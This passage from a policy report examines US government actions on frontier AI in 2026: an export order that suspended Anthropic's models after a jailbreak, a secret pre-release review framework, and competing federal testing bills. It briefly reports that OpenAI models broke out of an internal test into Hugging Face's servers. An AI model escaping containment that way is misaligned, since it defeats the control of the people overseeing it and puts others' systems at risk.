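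Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He argued that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But that would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block those answers, and the two sides disputed whether they did.

No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology startup with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, then dropped the case after it regained access.

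### What the order skipped

A public rule on frontier models would normally go through several steps that this order did not.

| Usual step | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | A phone call about four hours before the letter, by Anthropic's account |
| Published reasons | None; the public learned of the order from Anthropic |
| Review by other departments | None |
| Public comment | None |
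| Hearing or appeal | None, though officials negotiated with Anthropic |
| Criteria for lifting the order | None published |

Kessler told the House committee that the law did not require review by other departments, S&P Global (2026) reports. Four House members, two from each party, questioned the procedure in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the emerging technology law, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard.

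Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, makes a due-process objection that holds even if the government was right about the danger. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he says the jailbreak apparently surprised officials, who improvised with legal powers designed for other purposes and with "no due process for the affected company". He calls the result a de facto licensing regime and wants Congress to replace it with a proper legal framework. The R Street Institute, which opposes all licensing, criticises the procedure on similar grounds and notes that an executive order signed on 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing.

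R Street also objects that the government applied the controls selectively, to a company it disliked. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. An administration official responded that no other model had reached Mythos's level. That would justify treating Anthropic differently over Mythos's full abilities, but not over a jailbreak that produced only what weaker models could already do.

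Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives the best argument for acting before there is proof. A government can't take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting may mean acting too late. Hoefer distinguishes two standards. A government could restrict a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability. The second standard is easier to apply but covers many more models. It would also put more challengers at risk of an order, because a company can trail the leaders by a year and still have a model that finds software flaws.

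The argument for speed is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic could change Fable's safeguards or switch the model off at any time, which nobody can do with published weights. Attackers might still have obtained useful code while officials deliberated, so the government may have had good reason to demand an immediate pause. But officials can give written reasons the same day they order a pause and hold a hearing within the week. An emergency explains only the first few hours of silence, and officials had 18 days after the models went offline to do both.

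Anthropic favoured giving the government power to block releases, and Amodei had argued for this in an essay published days before the letter arrived. He wanted the power to come with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic, which Sacks accuses of seeking regulation for its own benefit, became the first target of a similar power without those protections.

### Where the customers went

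Data on American businesses show little sign that the order sent Anthropic's customers to its competitors. According to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which uses spending records from the corporate card provider Ramp, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 per cent, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points, to 39.5 per cent. Anthropic gained another 1.1 points in July.

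These figures count a business as a customer if it pays for any Anthropic product, so they would miss a company that kept its subscription but moved its hardest work elsewhere. Data from another card company, Slash, suggest that Anthropic may have lost some spending temporarily. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that Anthropic retook the lead in spending from OpenAI in July, after trailing in June. The two companies together received about 97.5 per cent of spending on AI platforms in June and 97.8 per cent in July, so hardly any spending shifted to their challengers.

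Most customers could keep using Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. Even in the month after Fable returned, it accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4 per cent of the money they spent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp attributes this to Fable's price. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures cited by the blogger Willison.

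Foreign customers had more reason to leave, and the American card data don't cover them. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. Shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the order, although the company had also just released a new open-weight model. Analysts expected governments to consider Chinese open models, and building their own, more seriously. In the United States, 5.8 per cent of businesses that spend on AI were using platforms that serve open and Chinese models in June, up from 4.5 per cent in January. But 93.2 per cent of the businesses using these platforms also paid Anthropic, so they were mostly adding a supplier rather than replacing one.

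The order hurt some small customers. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion claimed each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive. The government's first exemption, on 26 June, covered only selected organisations using Mythos, so Legion and other ordinary users of Fable had to wait for the final settlement.

### Could a smaller developer have survived?

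Anthropic had substantial resources for dealing with the order. It had recently raised $65 billion and had older models to sell. Its chief executive could call senior officials, and its engineers could fly to Washington and retrain a filter within days. It could also offer the government staff and computing power for joint research.

A rough calculation shows that having older models to sell limited Anthropic's loss. The suspension lasted 18 days, or 4.9 per cent of a year, so a developer whose only product was the suspended model would have lost about that share of its annual revenue, before counting customers who never came back. If Fable had earned 11.4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue during the suspension, as it later did among Ramp's businesses, the loss would have been about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and less if customers used the older models instead.

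The smaller company might also have no way to end the suspension. It would have to persuade officials who had published no criteria, perhaps without knowing anyone in the department. Investors might refuse to fund it until the order was lifted, and it might not survive that long without their money. Suing would be slow, and the government could end the lawsuit by withdrawing the order before a judge ruled on it, as Legion's case shows.

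This is still a prediction from one case, since no challenger has received such an order. Most challengers would not face one if the government applied such orders only to models at Mythos's level. A challenger would become vulnerable when it reached the frontier, which is also when it would start to threaten the incumbents. If it had already published its model's weights, it could not obey an order to cut off foreign users.

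Anthropic's size and contacts did not protect it from the order, which other large companies' contacts helped to bring about. But the settlement drew Anthropic closer to the government. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, with its own staff working beside the government's testers. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft an industry standard for judging jailbreaks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's planned stock market listing gave it another reason to settle, because investors would worry about a government that could switch its models off.

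Discretionary emergency powers can therefore punish one incumbent and still favour incumbents as a group. Anthropic lost sales and some independence, while the largest companies gained an early role in writing the standard that others may have to meet. A challenger could join later, but many of the choices would already have been made.

The draft standard might still help challengers. It gives a jailbreak a low score if weaker, widely available tools can do the same thing, and they often can when the jailbroken model trails the frontier. If applied fairly, the standard would protect a small developer from the kind of order Anthropic received. Foreign challengers may also gain if customers abroad stop trusting American suppliers, so the incumbents could lose business there even if they gain an advantage over domestic rivals.

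The government has kept its discretion in the meantime. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

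## Private arrangements between the White House and the largest labs

The voluntary process that Kessler mentioned comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. The White House reviewed the detailed rules with a group of large AI companies but has not published them. The terms of its 2023 voluntary agreement with AI companies were public.

### The 2023 commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven leading companies made voluntary commitments in July, and eight more joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also agreed to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish reports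 on what their systems could and could not do.

The White House presented the commitments as a bridge to regulation, which it said it was pursuing "urgently". It consulted 20 foreign governments, and Harris separately discussed AI's risks with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, but the public had no draft to comment on.

The commitments gave signatories little protection from competition. A company could sell AI without signing, and those that did sign faced no set penalty for breaking the commitments. Cohere and Stability, both challengers, joined two months after the first seven companies. Signatories could release model weights if they did so intentionally and had considered the security risks, so open developers remained free to publish. The first seven mainly gained influence, because their promises became the White House's example of responsible behaviour before Congress had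 passed any rules.

### Early access to models that can hack

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking ability, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. Each company originally chose its own partners, but by July the White House was choosing them, according to two people who spoke to CNBC. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays that report and adds that officials still called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

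OpenAI had accepted this kind of control in late June. Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026), in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, a court brief for the nonprofit Protect Democracy, say the government asked OpenAI to give its forthcoming models only to partners that officials had vetted, and that OpenAI agreed. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, identifies these as the GPT-5.6 models and says officials approved the partners one by one.

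There is a good security case for staggered access. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can help a criminal find the same flaws. The criminal can attack at once, while the company has to write a fix and get customers to install it. If defenders have the model a few weeks early, they can repair some of the flaws before attackers start looking. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Mythos had already shown that AI can find flaws faster than companies disclose and patch them.

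There are also reasons for the government to help choose the defenders. A lab has a commercial motive to favour its best customers, and it may not know which applicants have ties to a hostile state. The June order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Few of these organisations would be among a lab's best customers. But the White House has not said who the chosen partners are or how it picks them, so outsiders cannot check whether they include any hospitals or small banks.

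The value of early access depends on the model. A bank with early access to Mythos can repair its systems sooner than a rival without it. A general-purpose model can also help a company build products. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion, the small legal startup that sued over the export order. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), he says that with the newest models his team can finish a feature in days that would take weeks or even months with the previous generation. He doesn't know whether his competitors have early access, and he has found no way to apply for it. He calls the result a "two-tier market".

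Rothrock is also considering moving some of Legion's few engineers from product development to backup arrangements, such as running models on the company's own hardware, in case the government withdraws another model. He says that whether this is prudent or wasteful depends almost entirely on rules he can't read.

Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, argues that a secret regime "structurally favors incumbents over new entrants". Chavez, who founds and invests in AI startups, objects to the regime's secrecy rather than its strictness. He ran data companies under European and American privacy laws, which were demanding, but he could read them and design a business to comply. He also co-founded companies that helped others meet published rules, and nobody can offer that help when the rules are secret.

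His evidence of harm is weaker. He says secret rules discourage investment in challengers, yet his firm was about to finance two new AI startups and form a third. Neither he nor Rothrock quantifies lost sales or investment. Both were supporting a lawsuit to obtain the rules.

Chavez and Rothrock also run businesses that build on frontier models rather than compete with the labs. Early access therefore affects competition among the labs' customers most directly. It could still help the labs keep those customers. A partner that gets a model early will design its systems around that model, and Rothrock says changing models takes his company weeks of development.

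Government records suggest another advantage for the labs. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an official index of 28 messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September about which partners the government had cleared. According to the index, officials drew those partners from confidential customer lists they had received. If the labs nominate partners from among their own customers, the surest way to get early access is to already be an incumbent's customer. But a challenger whose models are less dangerous can sell them to everyone immediately.

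### What the June order says

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to a "covered frontier model" but doesn't define the term. It directs agencies to create classified tests of a model's hacking ability and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross that threshold. A developer therefore can't know whether the order covers its model until officials tell it, whereas the state laws in California, New York and Illinois use computing power and revenue, which a company can check for itself.

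Agencies had 60 days to design a framework "with AI developers". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

The order's 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 30, an ordinary customer would wait about two months.

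The order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It also says that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that officials leave off a partner list can't rely on the order to challenge its exclusion.

Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai much the same. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials will use the review to extract concessions, and notes that a classified threshold lets them widen or narrow the review's scope without telling the public. These fears became more plausible ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline.

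An official with that much discretion can also use it against an established developer. Allen (2026) says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that frontier models need rigorous testing, but that the Trump administration has set companies against one another for favourable treatment and retaliated against AI companies.

Both kinds of urgency shaped the order. Worry about AI-assisted hacking led to the tests and tight deadlines. But while an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days of review, the final version cut this to 30 after industry representatives said the longer period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge, O'Brien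 reported for the Associated Press. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

The industry used its influence to shorten the review, and companies with frontier models benefit most from a shorter review. This history makes it harder to argue that the incumbents wanted the review as a barrier to competitors.

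### Rules that only some companies have seen

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official would not say what was in it, and said there was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework.

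The next day officials went through the text with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) calls the text the current draft, and 高 reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. The companies at the meeting may therefore have been able to change the rules as well as read them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that small and open-source companies mostly had neither opportunity.

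Attendees told reporters some of what the framework contains. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited access for employees and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Several officials would share the work, with no single office in charge.

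The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people who knew the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios adds that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after release.

Open models had powerful supporters at the meeting. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to a coalition that opposes early restrictions on models, arguing that open models increase competition and help defenders. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before. Nobody has shown that Huang obtained the exemption. But small open developers had not been invited and depended on much larger companies to speak for them.

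The exemption for open models is odd on security grounds, because they can't be recalled after release, which makes testing them beforehand more important. The better defence is that open models were still less capable than the leading closed ones, so few would have reached the threshold anyway. American officials also had little hope of persuading Chinese developers to volunteer, and a review that delayed only American open models could have helped the Chinese ones.

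On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials were preparing to end the exemption for open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. This would make more sense for security, but an open developer would lose its exemption just as it caught up with the incumbents. No public text shows whether the change took effect.

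### Attempts to get the framework published

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked for the names of the participants, their terms and the legal basis for the arrangements. The agencies produced nothing, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

Eight days later 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the groups accept that the government may have good reason to withhold parts of the text. They object to a framework that officials share only with the largest companies, which they say puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. They warn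 that this could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the use of the largest labs' models.

The breadth of the coalition gives its complaint some weight, since groups that want strict AI rules rarely agree with groups that want almost none. But the letter warns about what secrecy "may" do and gives no example of a lab that lost customers or delayed a product because it hadn't seen the rules.

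Some of the signatories care more about whether the review works. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares it with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes him as saying that a rulebook restrains companies only if outsiders know the rules. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute similarly said that outsiders can't judge whether the tests measure anything relevant.

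The government replied to Protect Democracy on 30 October and withheld everything, although The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had struck an agreement in September. According to Bot Mutiny, the government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld, as the framework's legal authority. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release.

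That is hard to reconcile with the official's reported remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The seven pages may mention the classified threshold, but officials could black that out and release the rest. As of 6 November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. The index lists no later version, but it might not include one, because Protect Democracy had asked specifically for the version finished by 1 August.

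The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives a better argument for secrecy than officials had offered by September. If the government publishes what it checks, a sophisticated adversary also learns what the government doesn't check. But the article also points out that officials could keep the tests secret and still publish who conducts the review, how long it takes and what a developer must do. Those details would give a challenger most of what it needs while revealing very little to an attacker.

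Haste doesn't explain the secrecy either. A 60-day deadline made a long public consultation difficult, though officials did consult large companies. But by November the text had been finished for three months, and officials could have released its seven pages to the public and smaller developers without delaying any reviews.

### Does the review hold back the incumbents?

The framework could also have the opposite effect, burdening the leading labs and sparing those behind them. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies trying to catch up could benefit because they face fewer obstacles. The leaked terms support this, since they cover only the most capable closed models, which incumbents make. Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems would probably not be covered.

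The delay could take up a significant part of an incumbent's lead. Suppose an incumbent finishes a model on 1 January and an open-weight competitor releases an equally good one four months later, about the average gap Epoch AI found. If the review takes 30 days, the incumbent can sell its better model for three months instead of four, losing a quarter of its lead. Because officials want models that are nearly ready for release, the review is likely to add to the wait instead of running alongside the company's own work. The incumbent would lose less if some of its customers were trusted partners who could pay to use the model during the review.

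Delaying a model's release hurts a lab less if the lab can still use the model internally. Helen Toner, also of the Georgetown center, has argued that barriers to release would lengthen the period in which a company has an advanced model and the public doesn't. Encode quotes her as adding that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's servers, which supports her point, since a review shortly before release might have come too late to prevent the break-in.

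A lab that can't yet sell a model may still use it to write code and help develop the next one, the advantage Howard feared in 2023. The framework's limits on employee access may be meant to prevent this. Nolan reads them as restricting the company's own staff, though this isn't certain from the reports. If the limits are strict, a review slows the incumbent's research as well as its sales.

The framework therefore seems to burden mainly the incumbents, but they also have most of the knowledge of its rules. The table separates these two effects, using the terms reported in August.

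| Who | Burden of the review | Knowledge of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents with closed models | Up to 30 days before release to partners, plus security requirements | Officials briefed them in August |
| Closed challengers below the threshold | None until a model is covered | Mostly uninvited, and the threshold is classified |
| Open-weight developers | None, unless officials have since ended the exemption | Meta and Nvidia attended; small developers mostly did not |
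| Businesses that build on frontier models | A longer wait unless officials choose them | No published criteria for becoming a trusted partner |

Knowing the rules matters most to a challenger whose closed model is about to reach the threshold. An incumbent that attended the August meeting could start preparing secure storage and access logs straight away. The challenger might not learn that it needed them until it asked for a review. If its preparations then took two months, it would wait three months to release its model to partners, while the incumbent would wait one, even though both had the same 30-day review.

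The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, so a challenger can find out earlier. But it may have trouble learning whom to ask, because the White House had not put any single department or official in charge. Very few companies are in this position, but they are the ones most likely to displace an incumbent soon.

The secrecy matters much less to most small developers, because the review will never apply to a startup with a modest model. An open-weight developer near the frontier has more reason to worry, since it can't find out whether the reported exemption still stands. It might spend months on a model and discover shortly before releasing it that officials expect to see it first.

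Techdirt considers the framework "significantly worse" for small technology companies than Biden's and says the process is mostly about which companies get regulatory moats. It is doubtful that the framework is worse for small companies in direct costs, since Biden's reporting rule and Trump's review both apply to only a few of the most advanced developers. Techdirt's criticism is more convincing about access to the rules, since any challenger could read the draft of Biden's rule and object.

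Some open developers worry that being exempt will put them at a disadvantage. Nolan writes that they told reporters customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. PYMNTS says the difference had started to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing suppliers. Websites showed a similar preference for large vendors when the GDPR took effect.

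For now, secrecy weakens this effect. A bank can't easily prefer a reviewed model when the government doesn't publish which models it has reviewed. Rothrock complains that he can't tell whether a given model has been reviewed. If officials began announcing the results while still refusing to review open models, the incumbents could gain an advantage they don't clearly have today. Letting any developer request a review would avoid this.

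Publishing the rules would remove most of the incumbents' knowledge advantage without weakening the security review. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners. A small company could then at least apply for early access and, if officials refused, learn why. Some members of Congress would go further and replace the framework with a public law.

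## The 2026 federal proposals to test and block frontier models

In early June 2026, as the White House began work on its voluntary review, OpenAI, Anthropic and two members of Congress published three separate plans for a binding federal law. OpenAI's came out on 2 June, the congressional draft later that week, and Anthropic's on 10 June. All three would require the largest developers to undergo outside evaluation. They differ over who could stop a model, and those differences matter most to developers that publish their weights.

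### Amodei's case for acting now

Anthropic released its plan together with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought the steps policymakers were taking in 2026 were already at least a year behind the technology.

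This is an unusually explicit case of an incumbent citing safety as a reason for urgency. But Amodei wants Congress to pass a law faster; he isn't asking officials to bypass it. He concedes that governments are often slow for good reason, because they have grave powers that they shouldn't use hastily.

Amodei also says he did not ask for mandatory testing earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. In his view, a detailed law might well have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own safety policy. When a company fixes its requirements in advance, he says, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort.

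He thinks Anthropic's Mythos model changed the situation by showing that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. That supports his argument about hacking. Biological weapons and loss of control were still predictions in June, though loss of control looked less speculative in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test.

Amodei added that Anthropic intended to back its proposals with substantial money. Few challengers could match that spending, so Anthropic could have more influence over the final law than they would, even if its own draft treats them generously.

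### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

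Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start using an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk reports.

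The framework is milder than the aviation comparison suggests. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell a new plane. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could apparently release a model without waiting for permission. An agency could step in if it found one of four violations, including a missing report and a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek a fine, stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. This falls short of approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. A challenger therefore wouldn't have to wait months for a licence that an incumbent could get quickly.

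Anthropic also lists safeguards against favouritism. The agency might have to seek penalties in court and might be allowed to act only on the four violations. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast court review. But Anthropic offers these as options that legislators can "mix and match", so Congress could adopt the blocking power and leave out the protections.

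One of the safeguards could also backfire. If the agency can't act on its own view of the risk, it depends heavily on the evaluator's. It could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it might have no grounds to intervene if a qualified evaluator was too lenient.

OpenAI proposed giving the government less power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through the company's plan line by line. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their most capable models before release, once the center had enough staff and expertise. The center could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if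 it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Khan finds that OpenAI described the override of state laws in far more detail than the system that would replace them. OpenAI doesn't say where the threshold for "the most capable" models is or define "severe risk". There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and OpenAI leaves the center to work out methods with the industry's help. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers. If Congress overrode state laws before the new system was ready, developers would have neither set of rules to follow for a time.

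Khan also criticises the deadline rule because it lets models go out untested whenever the regulator is too busy. But the rule helps competition, because a slow official couldn't hold up a challenger with no contacts in Washington past the deadline. Khan suggests giving the center a limited extension when it runs late, which would keep most of the protection against delay and make an untested release less likely.

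### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the congressional draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which covered schools, jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. "Congress can't afford to wait," they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

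Large frontier developers would have had to hire a government-licensed private evaluator, called an independent verification organisation, to check them twice a year. They could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the proposal would have barred states from specifically regulating AI development for three years.

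The override was unpopular. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan so far but thought the override was so broad that the plan would do more harm than good as written.

On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, says the window for getting AI policy right is closing, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the situation "a four-alarm fire".

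Even so, the sponsors seem to have followed every ordinary step. They published a draft, took criticism and sent the revised bill to committee, and Peters credits researchers and civil society groups with improving it. The revision narrowed the override but removed its expiry date. It also dropped the draft's whistleblower section, although both Anthropic and OpenAI had called for whistleblower protection.

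The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; registration |
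| Very large | Also had revenue over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

The middle tier would narrow the gap in the state laws for labs with ample investor funding but few sales. A lab that spent billions of dollars but earned only $60 million would need a safety framework and an audit.

The bill is also tougher than the California and New York laws on the bottom tier. Any frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues, while the states' civil penalties apply only to large ones. The bill's definition of a frontier developer counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, but it doesn't make clear whether a startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model qualifies. The sponsors probably don't want to include such startups,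 since Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and another sponsor, says the bill targets only a handful of companies. They could clarify this by adding a sentence to the definition.

### The power to switch a model off

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The secretary's order could cover a company's internal use of the model as well as its release. Developers would not need permission before releasing a model.

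The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The order would have to state its basis and the criteria for lifting it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. If the risk was too imminent for that, the secretary would have to explain why in writing. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings.

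Anthropic got almost none of this in June. But the bill still leaves a small developer exposed, because it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. A company with one product could lose 45 days of sales, about 12 per cent of a year's revenue, before it could bring any other legal challenge.

The bill also might not prevent another order like the one in June. It would be the government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter relied on export law and national security. A future secretary could claim that the bill doesn't cover orders on those grounds.

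### State laws and the bill's progress

The bill would stop states from requiring developers to be open about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

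Khan's worry about timing also applies here. The bill sets no separate starting date for the override, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. The incumbents could therefore be free of their main state duties for up to a year before the federal ones began. This would benefit them, though it wouldn't do much harm to smaller competitors, which have few duties under the state laws anyway. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying the override until the federal duties start.

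The bill has not become law. In August, after the OpenAI break-out, Subramanyam wanted the committee to debate the bill in September and amend it to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That was just over three months after Amodei complained about slow legislatures.

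### Would testing shut out challengers?

On the day Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) makes that accusation at length. In it, regulatory adviser Eric Miller says that only companies with Anthropic's resources could afford independent testing and that a ten-person startup could never staff the compliance work. He compares the plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

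In August, Amodei answered this kind of criticism in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker on X. He said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, by exempting companies below a threshold and supporting stricter tests for the most capable models.

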